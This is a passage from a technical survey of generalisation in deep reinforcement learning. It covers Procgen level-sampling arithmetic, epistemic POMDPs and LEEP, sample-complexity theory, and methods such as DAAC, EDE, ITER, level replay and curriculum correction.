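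Procgen scores from different years may not be comparable, even when both papers report using the standard test. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard test as training on 200 levels, which is the recommendation for the easy setting, but the benchmark's default is the hard setting, with 500 levels. The two settings also differ by a factor of eight in training steps and have different normalisation constants in most games. A new method may therefore score higher than an old one only because it was tested on the easy setting.

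## What a small sample of environments leaves undecided

The CoinRun and Procgen curves show that an agent can need thousands of training levels before it does about as well on new levels from the same distribution as on the training levels. A smaller sample leaves out many kinds of level, and the levels it contains may fit several different ideas of how the missing ones work.

### What the sample leaves out

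Suppose that 0.5% of a game's levels contain a lift, and an agent trains on 200 levels drawn at random. On average, one of the 200 will have a lift. But the chance that none of them does is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so 37% of agents trained this way would meet their first lift during the test. In general, n independent draws miss a kind of level that has probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Missing the lifts hardly affects the average score, because they appear in so few test levels. Missing rare kinds of level matters more when a game has many of them. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds, the chance that any given kind is absent from 200 training levels is 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. About 82% of test levels are therefore of a kind the agent has never seen, even though training and test levels come from the same distribution. The figure falls to 61% with 500 training levels, 37% with 1,000 and 5%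 with about 3,000.

When some kinds are more common than others, the expected share of test levels from unseen kinds is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ, where pₖ is the probability of kind k and n is the number of training levels. Researchers seldom know these probabilities, but if they can sort levels into kinds, they can use the Good–Turing estimate, which is roughly the share of training levels that are the only one of their kind. In the example, that would be about 164 of the 200, or 82%.

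### When missing levels do no harm

CoinRun has 2³² possible seeds, and 16,000 training levels cover about 0.0004% of them. After training on 16,000 levels, the deeper network solved 97.8% of the test levels. Hardly any of those test levels can have been in its training set, so it must have learned skills that also worked on levels it hadn't seen.

Whether a missing level matters depends on how much it has in common with the sampled ones. Suppose a game's levels have ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a saw or a locked door, each present half the time independently of the others. That makes 1,024 combinations, and 200 training levels again miss about 82% of them. But each feature appears in about 100 training levels, and each pair of features appears together in about 50. If the agent can deal with each feature separately, it has had plenty of practice for every level. If the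 correct move depends on all ten features at once, like the code to a safe, practice on other combinations doesn't help.

With a continuous context such as friction, training at one value can help the agent at nearby values. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* assumes that transitions and rewards vary regularly with the context, and uses this to train an agent for other contexts with experience from only one. For control tasks with deterministic transitions, it adds artificial samples to the training data. This worked in simulations, but it depends on the assumed regularity, and transitions and rewards don't vary regularly with a level seed.

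### Several environments can fit the same evidence

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a small sample creates a problem that supervised learning doesn't have. They imagine a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can find them by looking through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by following an illustrated map that shows exactly where they are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

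The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense, but the robot has not learned to read maps it hasn't seen. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this argument.

Let M be the complete contextual MDP, including every zoo and the correct reading of every map, and let D be the evidence from the training contexts. Many versions of M are consistent with D, and these are the same for the training zoos but differ for others. A prior distribution P(M) gives the plausibility of each version before training, and combining it with D gives the posterior P(M|D).

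At test time, one version is true, but the agent doesn't know which. Its situation is the same as in a game where someone secretly draws M from the posterior before each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The agent sees the state but not M, which makes the game a partially observable MDP. Ghosh and colleagues call it the *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know, as opposed to something its sensors can't detect. If the true M really was drawn from the prior, a policy's expected test return is

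J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D).

The best policy for the test is therefore the best policy for this POMDP. It can differ from the best policy for the training contexts even when the agent is given the context, because a robot that sees the whole map may still be unable to interpret it.

### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category. It loses a point for each wrong guess and tries the same picture again, up to a limit of 20 guesses. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. To rule out poor exploration, which can also harm generalisation, they gave it a recorded example of every possible guess for every training picture.

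When the DQN agent got a new picture wrong, it repeated the guess at every remaining step, since its policy depended only on the picture, which hadn't changed. Training couldn't correct this, because the best action for a training picture is always to name the right category. Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN agent with one that guessed at random after its first mistake and another that tried categories from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures.

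Suppose there are only two possible labels and, given the evidence, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has a probability of 0.4. An agent that always guesses A is right on its first guess in 60% of cases and never right in the other 40%.

If the agent has no memory and picks label y with probability π(y) each time, it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct. The overall average is Σ p(y)/π(y), where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. If A is correct with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, guessing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time takes 0.6/0.6 + 0.4/0.4 = 2 guesses on average. An agent that remembers its failures can guess A first and then B if A is wrong, which takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses on average.

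Guessing each label with the probability the agent assigns to it takes 2 guesses on average, the same as tossing a coin. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory picks labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. In the second column of the table, the agent has ten labels, one with probability 0.9 and nine that share the remaining 0.1 equally.

| Strategy | Average guesses, two labels | Average guesses, ten labels |
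|---|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest label | 1 in 60% of cases, otherwise never right | 1 in 90% of cases, otherwise never right |
| Guess in proportion to the probabilities | 2 | 10 |
| Guess in proportion to their square roots | 1.98 | 3.6 |
| Remember failures and try the next likeliest | 1.4 | 1.5 |

In ordinary classification, the program gets one attempt at each picture, so the best it can do is name the most likely label. In reinforcement learning, the same uncertainty can do much more harm because the agent may repeat its mistake for a whole episode. The agent also has more ways to limit the harm, but ordinary training gives it little incentive to learn them.

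### Good policies for the wrong environment

An agent wouldn't need to know which environment it was in if a single policy were optimal in every environment that fits the evidence, but it isn't enough for the policy to be optimal in almost all of them. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 points per step in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns zero. A policy that always takes the action is optimal with probability 0.99, but its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per step. Choosing at random between acting and doing nothing would lose only half as much. Ghosh and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still do worse than random behaviour.

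The best choice may even be wrong in every possible environment. Suppose one action earns 1 point in environment A and loses 2 in environment B, and another does the reverse. If A and B are equally likely, each action loses half a point on average. A policy without memory should take neither action and score zero, even though in each environment one of the actions would earn 1 point. An agent with memory could try one action, see the reward and choose correctly from then on.

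Researchers often encourage an agent to act more randomly by rewarding the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. This can help in the guessing game, but only if the agent acts randomly at the right steps. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns with the goal at either the far left or the far right. After a failed attempt, the agent returns to the top. An agent without memory should choose its first turn at random and then keep going in the same direction. In a tree 50 levels deep, if it has a 5% chance of a wrong turn at each later step, it reaches one of the two possible goals in only 8% of attempts.

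### LEEP

Computing the exact posterior over a family of games isn't feasible, so Ghosh and colleagues designed a rough approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains several policies on different samples of the training levels and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Each sample comes from *bootstrapping*, which means drawing from the training levels with replacement. Drawing 200 times from 200 levels gives about 127 different ones and misses the other 37%. Each policy therefore trains on a slightly different picture of the game. The final policy combines them by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it:

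π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σₐ′ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′|s).

If three policies choose left with probability 0.9 and a fourth chooses right with probability 0.9, taking the maximum probability for each action and rescaling gives a combined policy that goes each way half the time. A simple average would go left 70% of the time. Taking the maximum keeps an action available if even one policy gives it a high probability.

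Each policy trains with PPO on its own levels and is also penalised for differing from the combined policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A policy that has memorised what to do in one level is therefore penalised if the combined policy would act differently there.

The tests of LEEP used the easy version of four Procgen games, with 200 training levels, four policies and five random seeds. Together, the four policies used as much experience as the single PPO agent they were compared with, which already received an entropy bonus. LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish with less variation between runs. LEEP's generalisation gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until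 it was worse than that of its initial, untrained policy, which didn't happen with LEEP.

Further comparisons in Maze and Heist helped show what each part of the method contributes. An ensemble trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and averaging the policies worked worse than taking the maximum. Distral, a method for learning many tasks at once that also penalises disagreement, sped up training but didn't generalise as well as LEEP.

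These results suggest that accounting for uncertainty helps, but they don't isolate the reason as well as the guessing game does. Penalising disagreement could also help by making it harder to memorise levels. The policies had no memory, so they couldn't rule out failed attempts, and ruling them out was by far the best strategy in the guessing game. Ghosh and colleagues also tuned the penalty on Maze and chose games where earlier work had found large gaps, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. They describe LEEP as a crude approximation because it uses few samples from the posterior.

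### How many environments are enough?

A simple calculation gives a first answer. Suppose that a researcher chooses among m policies fixed in advance, with returns between 0 and 1, by measuring each one's average return on n training contexts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the winner is within ε of the best of the m on the whole distribution if

n ≥ 2 ln(2m/δ)/ε².

For a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 3,500 contexts. A billion policies would raise this to only about 4,900, because n grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. Halving ε, however, quadruples n.

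Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, prove a similar result for a learner that has to discover the transitions and rewards by acting. It needs on the order of log N/ε² environments, where N is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class. This is the same rate as in supervised learning. The learner also needs enough episodes in each environment, but more episodes don't make up for too few environments.

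This is consistent with the claim that generalisation is harder in reinforcement learning, because Ye and colleagues measure success against the best single policy for the whole distribution, which may itself be a poor compromise. They also consider the stricter goal of doing nearly as well in each test environment as a policy designed for it. No amount of training can guarantee this if the environments look the same but reward opposite actions, as in Biedenkapp's example with two contexts.

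The guarantee is also of little use when the sample is small and the agent can recognise individual levels. If a policy can choose a separate action for every state, log N grows roughly with the number of states. In a game where every level has its own screens, there are at least as many states as levels, so the bound is larger than the number of levels in the game. The bound is useful only if the policy class forces the agent to treat some levels alike.

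*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that learn from recorded data without acting. Its error bound for one algorithm has two parts. The first is √(log N/n), which shrinks only when the data come from more environments. The second depends on how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. A million extra recordings from the same 200 environments can therefore shrink only the second part.

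Each recording also needs a label for the environment it came from. Without labels, the merged data look as if they came from a single average environment, and learning the best policy for it can give very poor results. Wang and colleagues give an example with recordings of near-optimal players, who mostly use an action only where it works well. In the merged data, two actions appear to earn 1 point every time, although they earn 0 on average across the environments. A third action looks worthless but would earn half a point.

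### Agents with memory

Remembering failures helped a lot in the guessing game, but memory also gives an agent many more possible policies, because the agent can respond differently to every history. In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) study how many environments such an agent needs. They let it practise in N sampled environments without a time limit and compare it with the *Bayes-optimal* policy, the best history-dependent policy when the distribution of environments is known.

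Applying the calculation above gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps T. Tamar and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. Their example has 2ᵀ environments, each identified by a string of T binary digits. As the agent moves, the states it visits usually spell out the string, and its final action has to match the environment. Nothing it learns about one string applies to another. If the strings are equally likely, even 2ᵀ random draws miss about 37% of them, by the same calculation as for the lifts. For T = 20, just over a million training environments would still leave out more than a third of the possibilities.

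They then add a penalty that discourages the policy from committing too strongly to any action, so that removing one training environment changes the policy only slightly. For a finite set of environments, this gives a bound without an exponential dependence on T, but the bound depends on P_min, the probability of the rarest environment, and includes a term proportional to exp(−N·P_min/8). With 1,000 equally likely environments, reducing that exponential to 0.05 takes about 24,000 draws, or about 24 per environment on average. The penalty also gives the agent no information about environments it hasn't sampled. In the binary-string example, P_min is 2⁻ᵀ, so the exponential dependence on T returns.

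Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, take advantage of similarity between environments. They describe each one by d numbers and assume that nearby points have similar probabilities. From the n sampled points, they estimate the full distribution by placing a smooth bump over each, and then find the best policy for that estimate. Its regret is at most proportional to

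T · (log n/n)^(α/(2α + d)),

where α is between 0 and 1 and describes how smooth the distribution is. The bound now grows only linearly with T, but the constant in front can also grow with d, and n has to rise exponentially with d. For α = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many environments when d = 1 and 4,096 times as many when d = 10.

The result is therefore most useful when environments differ in few ways. In one example, an agent looks for a goal somewhere on a semicircle. The agent can be in infinitely many positions in two dimensions, but one number, the goal's angle, describes each environment. Adding a similar smoothing step to VariBAD, an existing method for agents that infer their task as they go, improved its performance on unseen tasks. *MAMBA* (2024) develops bounds for tasks made up of smaller sub-tasks. Treating such a task as a whole would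 make the number of training tasks required grow exponentially with the total number of dimensions across its sub-tasks.

### If the agent can try again

Much of this difficulty comes from scoring the agent on a single episode. Tamar and colleagues note that in their binary-string example, an agent that gets k episodes in the same environment can use the first to discover the correct final action, so it makes at most one mistake in k episodes, whatever its training data contained.

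Ye and colleagues analyse this kind of test more generally. Before the test, their algorithm builds a small set of policies that between them work well in nearly all environments. During the test, it tries the policy with the highest expected return and discards it if the actual return falls short. This is the same strategy of remembering failures, applied to whole policies instead of labels. Over K test episodes, the total loss is on the order of √(C·K), where C is the smallest number of environments that together have a probability above 1 − 1/√K. If all 1,000 environments are equally likely, C stays close to 1,000 when K is large. If a few are much more common than the rest, C can be far smaller, and the earlier training avoids a lot of trial and error.

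The advantage may not last. Ye and colleagues prove that for some sets of environments, an agent that knows the distribution exactly still has at least one sixteenth of the long-run regret that a suitable algorithm has without that knowledge. Over a long run, the agent learns most of what it needs from the test environment.

### When good policies are hard to find

Seeing many environments isn't always enough. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) lets the learner sample environments without limit and counts only its queries, each of which reveals the result of one action in one state. The paper's main example is hard even though all environments have the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, their rewards differ only slightly, and any one of them can be solved efficiently. One policy is also optimal from the starting state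 in every environment. The paper calls this combination of similarity and a shared optimal policy *Weak Proximity*.

The learner may still need exponentially many queries to find a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best in a simple class of policies. With two actions, 50 steps and enough features to describe each state, it may need on the order of 2⁵⁰ queries, or about 10¹⁵. The environments form a tree of possible action sequences, and small reward differences make it hard to find the route that works in all of them. Solving the environments one at a time doesn't help find it, because the best route found in one may fail in the next.

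The size of the reward differences between environments matters. If rewards differ by at most ξ at each of H steps, a policy's return can differ by at most ξH between two environments. Over 100 steps, a difference of 0.0001 per step adds up to at most 0.01, so solving one environment almost solves them all. A difference of 0.01 per step can add up to 1, the full range of possible returns in this setting. The hard example has differences of order 1/H, just large enough for this to happen.

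The problem becomes manageable under Strong Proximity, where one policy is nearly optimal in every environment from every state, even states it would not normally reach. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, Malik and colleagues can build a good policy one action at a time. At each step, they estimate the best return still possible after each action in many sampled environments and choose the action with the highest average. Under Weak Proximity, this average can be misleading because, after a wrong action, the full reward may still be reachable in every environment but by a different route in each, so no single policy can collect it in all of them.

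Manageable here means that the number of samples needed grows polynomially, and it can still be large. For 20 steps, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Malik and colleagues' formula gives about 323,000 sampled environments for each of the 20 steps. They call the setting a toy one and say it is several steps removed from practice.

### Worst cases and benchmarks

None of these theorems predicts how many levels an agent needs in a particular game. The hardness results prove that difficult families of environments exist, but not that CoinRun or Procgen is one of them. The positive results give a number of environments that is enough, but often far more than necessary. For a network with a million adjustable parameters, log N can be about a million, so log N/ε² is around 100 million environments for ε = 0.1. When CoinRun's deeper network was trained on 4,000 levels, its test score was within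 two percentage points of its training score.

The benchmark results don't rule out the worst cases either, since designers build games that people can learn, with objects that behave the same way from level to level. In a family of environments closer to the binary strings, test performance would rise only as fast as the training set covered the possibilities, and it could stay low even with a very large sample.

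A low test score also doesn't prove that the training levels contained too little information. When both networks trained on 500 CoinRun levels from the same distribution, the deeper one solved almost ten percentage points more of the test levels than the small one. At least that much of the small network's shortfall therefore came from how it learned rather than from a lack of levels.

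## How the training process widens the gap, and what narrows it

Besides network size, an agent's performance on new levels also depends on what the network has to predict, which states the agent visits, how its data change during training and how often it plays each level. A researcher can change all of these without adding training levels. Unless stated otherwise, the Procgen results below come from the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps.

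### Value predictions that identify the level

PPO learns a policy and an estimate of each state's *value*, the expected return from that state onwards. It uses these estimates to calculate an action's *advantage*, how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. When the agent learns from images, one network usually produces both the policy and the value estimates, so learning to predict values also affects the features the policy uses.

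Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the policy and the value function need different information. They compare two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game that gives 10 points for reaching a goal somewhere to the right. Both levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs and the same correct move, but a PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the opening states would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1 points. The objects don't show how long each level is, but one level has a black background and the other a blue one. A network can therefore predict both values by learning which background goes with which length, which is useless in a new level.

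The value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels seemed to reflect how far it was from the end. They rose almost linearly as it moved through a Ninja level, as the true value does. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't follow this pattern. Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO on six sets of between 200 and 10,000 levels, and found that larger sets led to higher test scores and larger errors in the value predictions. On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that memorising values harms the policy, because more levels are harder to memorise whether or not it does.

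Changing the network tests the harm more directly. In an earlier experiment by Cobbe and others, agents with fully separate policy and value networks made no progress in many games, apparently because the policy's training signal is too sparse and noisy to produce good features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore designed DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), in which a separate network predicts the value while the policy network also predicts the advantage. The advantage compares actions within one state, so it should depend less on the length of the level than the value does.

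A second version, IDAAC, adds a small network that takes the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and predicts which screen came first. The policy network learns to make this prediction as hard as possible, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level is left.

Over all 16 games and ten runs per game, IDAAC's average test score was 64% above PPO's, and its average training score was 32% above. DAAC's test score was 62% above PPO's, so IDAAC's extra network contributed little. BigFish and Plunder also inflate the average. In the per-game scores from *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023), IDAAC's test score is about five times PPO's in BigFish and four and a half times in Plunder. In the other 14 games, the average improvement is about a third.

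| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

In BigFish, the generalisation gap shrinks from 5.5 to 3.3 even though the training score more than doubles. In Maze it shrinks from 3.6 to 0.8, but almost entirely because the agent does worse in training.

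Raileanu and Fergus also tested two partial versions of DAAC in four games. One kept the separate value network but trained the policy network to predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network to predict policy, value and advantage. Both did worse than DAAC. The single network's result suggests that predicting the advantage isn't enough if value predictions still shape the policy's features. However, both versions did worse on the training levels too, so some of DAAC's improvement comes from learning the game better. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical explanation for why advantages work so well.

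### States the agent never visits

In supervised learning, a model's predictions don't affect its training data. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, and as it improves, it spends more and more time on the route it already takes most often. If something in a new level pushes it off that route, it may not have learned how to get back.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this without a neural network. Their agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid, always starts in the same corner and earns 2 points for reaching a neighbouring corner, minus a small penalty for each step. At test, it starts in a third corner, further from the goal. Since the start never varies in training, this is strictly an OOD test. The agent keeps a table with one *Q-value* for each state and action, which is the return it expects after taking that action in that state. With a table, the agent can't apply what it learns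 about one square to another that looks similar, so the quality of a network's features can't explain the results.

They compared two ways of exploring. The first, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. The second always takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, and c sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Both agents learned to play optimally from the training corner. From the test corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route over 100 runs, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and varied a lot from run to run. Jiang and colleagues chose ε and c by test return, so this compares each strategy at its best. The best ε was 0.9, which means that even an agent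 acting at random most of the time didn't explore the grid well enough.

Factors other than exploration also mattered. Two other algorithms with simple exploration beat the ε-greedy agent, though they didn't beat the agent with the bonus. Jiang and colleagues think this is because these two algorithms learn from whole episodes, so a single success immediately improves the estimates for every state along the way. The ε-greedy agent updates one step at a time and has to visit a state repeatedly before its estimate for that state reflects the reward.

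#### Exploring Procgen

Counting visits is impractical when almost every screen is new. For larger games, Jiang and colleagues instead propose EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), which trains five versions of the network's final layers and explores where their predictions disagree.

More practice can't remove all uncertainty, however. If the same opening screen leads to 0 points in half the levels and 10 in the other half, the agent can't learn which to expect. Each version therefore predicts a distribution of returns, represented by 200 quantiles, and the exploration bonus depends only on how much the versions' predictions differ for the same quantile. If two versions both predict an even chance of 0 or 10, there is no bonus. If one predicts 0 for certain and the other 10, the bonus is large, because more experience could resolve the difference. In one comparison, agents that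 explored using both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse in training and at test.

EDE's interquartile mean on the test levels was more than twice that of QR-DQN, a version of DQN that also predicts distributions but explores with ε-greedy. Compared with PPO, EDE had a higher average test score in eight games and a lower one in the other eight. The results ranged from Dodgeball, where EDE scored 13.3 and PPO 1.6, to Miner, where EDE scored 0.7 and PPO 8.4. Jiang and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind still struggle in games that need long-range planning.

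A higher test score also didn't always mean a smaller gap. In BigFish, EDE scored 27.5 in training and 22.1 at test, so its gap of 5.4 was about the same as PPO's. Much of EDE's benefit may come from better learning in general. It also helped in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, so there is no small training sample to overfit. EDE scored 11.7% in Crafter, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the algorithm it was built on. Each training step takes about two and a half times as long with EDE as with QR-DQN.

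### Reachable and unreachable test levels

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions from a training start has a non-zero probability of leading to it, and *unreachable* otherwise. The test corner in the grid is reachable, because the agent could have walked there during training. A new Procgen level may have walls in different places, which makes its states unreachable, because no action in the training levels moves the walls.

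An agent that plays optimally from every state reachable in training will pass any test that starts in one of those states, even if it has memorised them all. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) concedes that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this. There is no comparable guarantee when a test starts in an unreachable state. An unreachable state isn't necessarily out-of-distribution, since levels drawn from the training distribution can also be unreachable.

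Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents in a small grid divided into four rooms. The 40 training starts differed in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent, and in the direction the agent faced. DQN stores its experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of it. The buffer in this experiment could hold all 500,000 training steps. Every agent began by acting at random and gradually did so less often, over 50,000 steps for some agents and over the entire training run for others.

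Over 100 runs of each schedule, more exploration raised the test return and barely affected the training return, so the gap narrowed because test performance improved. The test return rose both on 40 reachable starts, where only the agent's position and direction were new, and on 40 unreachable ones, where the doorways had also moved. The training levels, the algorithm and the number of steps stayed the same, which isolates exploration as the cause fairly well.

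*Explore-Go* offers an explanation for why exploring old layouts should help in new ones, using a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. The agent has four training tasks, each with a different background colour and starting arm. If it always takes the shortest route, it moves in only one direction for each colour. It could learn "go down on red" without making a mistake in training, and then fail when the background is purple. But extra passages connect the ends of the arms, so an agent that wanders will encounter every colour on every arm. It then has to learn to choose its direction based on its position, which also works with a new colour.

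The method starts each episode with a random number of exploratory steps, up to a fixed maximum. PPO then takes over and learns from the rest of the episode. On the cross, with up to eight exploratory steps, final training performance was about the same as with ordinary PPO, and performance on new colours was significantly better.

The results on Procgen were much weaker. Random steps don't get far in these games, so Weltevrede and colleagues trained a second agent to seek out unfamiliar screens and let it play for up to 200 steps at the start of each episode. With five runs per game, test performance seemed better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and no different in the other 11 games. In the three games where performance seemed better, other objects move independently, so the situation changes even if the player hardly explores. Weltevrede and colleagues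 suspect their exploring agent wasn't very good. PPO also had less to learn from, because the exploratory steps counted towards the 25 million steps but weren't used to train it.

### What early training leaves behind

An agent's training data change even when its levels are fixed and the environment is stationary. At first the agent sees only states close to the start, and it reaches later ones as it improves. The values it has to predict also change with its policy, and it calculates its targets partly from its own imperfect predictions. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this *transient non-stationarity* because the data settle down as the policy does. The network may keep too much of what it learned from the early data.

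Changing a reinforcement-learning agent's data also affects how it explores, so Igl and colleagues first tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They trained networks for 2,500 passes through the data and altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version, the network started with a small part of the data and gradually received the rest. In another, all the labels were wrong at first and became correct over time. In a third, the network received new wrong labels on every pass. For the last 1,500 passes, every network trained on all the data with correct labels. Their final training accuracy was almost the same as that of a network trained normally, but their test accuracy was considerably lower and had stopped improving.

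Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are reasonably useful, even if better ones exist. They call these *legacy features*. To test this, they trained networks on partly corrupted data and then on correct data. After the first stage, they measured how useful the features were by training only a new final layer on the correct data. When test accuracy with the new layer was about 30%, the early training did little lasting harm. When it was about 60%, the network ended up clearly worse, apparently because the second stage replaced poor features but not mediocre ones. Since the networks with the poorest features recovered, loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, is unlikely to be the main cause.

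Because the damaged networks still classified their training images well, Igl and colleagues trained new networks to copy their answers on those images, without using the true labels. The new networks matched the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data.

ITER (Iterated Relearning) applies this to reinforcement learning:

1. Train an agent with PPO or a similar algorithm.
2. Create a new network with random weights, and train it to match the agent's policy and value estimates on the agent's current data.
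3. Replace the old network with the new one, continue training and repeat.

The new network can learn from the same data while the old one is still training, so ITER needs more computation but no extra steps in the environment. The old network changes a little in the meantime, though far less than it did when it was learning from scratch.

ITER improved PPO's average test score across six Procgen games, with 500 training levels and five runs for each game. In Climber, the test score rose but the training score didn't, as one would expect if the new network had learned better features. In BigFish, both scores rose. All the agents already used a penalty on large weights, so this common form of regularisation hadn't been enough to solve the problem. But Igl and colleagues chose games in which PPO beat a random policy and still had a large gap between training and test scores, so the average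 improvement may not apply to the other ten Procgen games.

The Procgen experiment doesn't prove that changing data caused the original gap. Igl and colleagues note that in supervised learning, training a fresh network to copy an old one can improve test accuracy even if the data never changed. The experiment with photographs provides better evidence for the cause because the researchers controlled the change directly, but corrupted labels only roughly imitate an agent's early experience.

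### Choosing which levels to play

An agent usually plays all its training levels equally often, even any it has already mastered. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Minqi Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, records how wrong the agent's value predictions were in each level. It replays levels with large errors more often, on the assumption that the agent still has something to learn there, and reserves some of the time for levels the agent hasn't played recently.

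In Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, PLR's average test score was 28% above PPO's and its training score 7% above. The training figure is doubtful, because the training scores that Jiang and colleagues list for each game average only about 71% of PPO's, and in StarPilot, PLR supposedly scored 2.6 in training but 27.9 at test. Some scores may have come from the levels as PLR replayed them, with the difficult ones appearing most often. To measure a generalisation gap for such a method, researchers should let the finished agent play all its training levels equally often.

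In their 2024 paper on *data-regularised environment design* (DRED), Garcin and colleagues offered a reason why PLR might reduce overfitting. When the policy and value function share part of a network, replaying levels with large value errors reduces how much the network's features reveal about which training level the agent is in. This fits Raileanu and Fergus's account, in which accurate value predictions can be a sign that the agent recognises a level, because PLR plays such levels less often.

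*Unsupervised environment design* goes further by letting an algorithm choose from all possible levels, or generate them. The algorithm typically looks for levels where the agent falls well short of the best achievable return, which creates a *curriculum* that gets harder as the agent improves. But a method that can create levels at will isn't directly comparable with one that has only 200, because it may do better simply from having seen more of the game.

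### When a curriculum changes the best policy

A curriculum replaces p with another distribution, r. This mainly changes what the agent practises most, but if something relevant about the level is hidden from the agent, the new distribution can also change what the agent should do.

Suppose a prize is behind the left door in 80% of levels and behind the right door in 20%. The agent can't see the prize and may open only one door. The best policy is to go left, which succeeds 80% of the time. Once the agent learns this, it makes its largest errors in levels where the prize is on the right. If the curriculum replays those levels until they make up 60% of training, going right becomes the better choice during training. The agent then finds the prize in 60% of training episodes but only 20% of test episodes, which keep the original split. The change in the training distribution would cause this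 gap even if the agent learned perfectly from its training data.

If both distributions are known, one correction is to weight each level's result by p(c)/r(c):

J(π, p) = E[(p(c)/r(c)) · R(π, c)], with c drawn from r.

In the example, levels with the prize on the left get a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and levels with it on the right get 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The expected score for going left is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 again. The formula works only if r includes every level that can occur under p, and very large weights make the estimates noisy.

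In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), Minqi Jiang and others named this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Their correction, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose the levels but redraws the hidden part of each level according to its probability under p, given what the agent has observed so far. In the example, the agent would learn as if the prize were on the left 80% of the time, whichever level the curriculum had picked. SAMPLR preserves the best policy for p, but researchers need to know p and have a simulator that can start from a chosen state.

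Garcin and colleagues found that existing environment-design methods could shift the training distribution enough to harm performance on new levels. To prevent this, their method, DRED, fits a generative model to an initial sample of levels and uses it to create more. They report better zero-shot performance with DRED than with level replay or earlier environment-design methods. However, the generated levels can only reflect what is in the initial sample.

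### Altering the images

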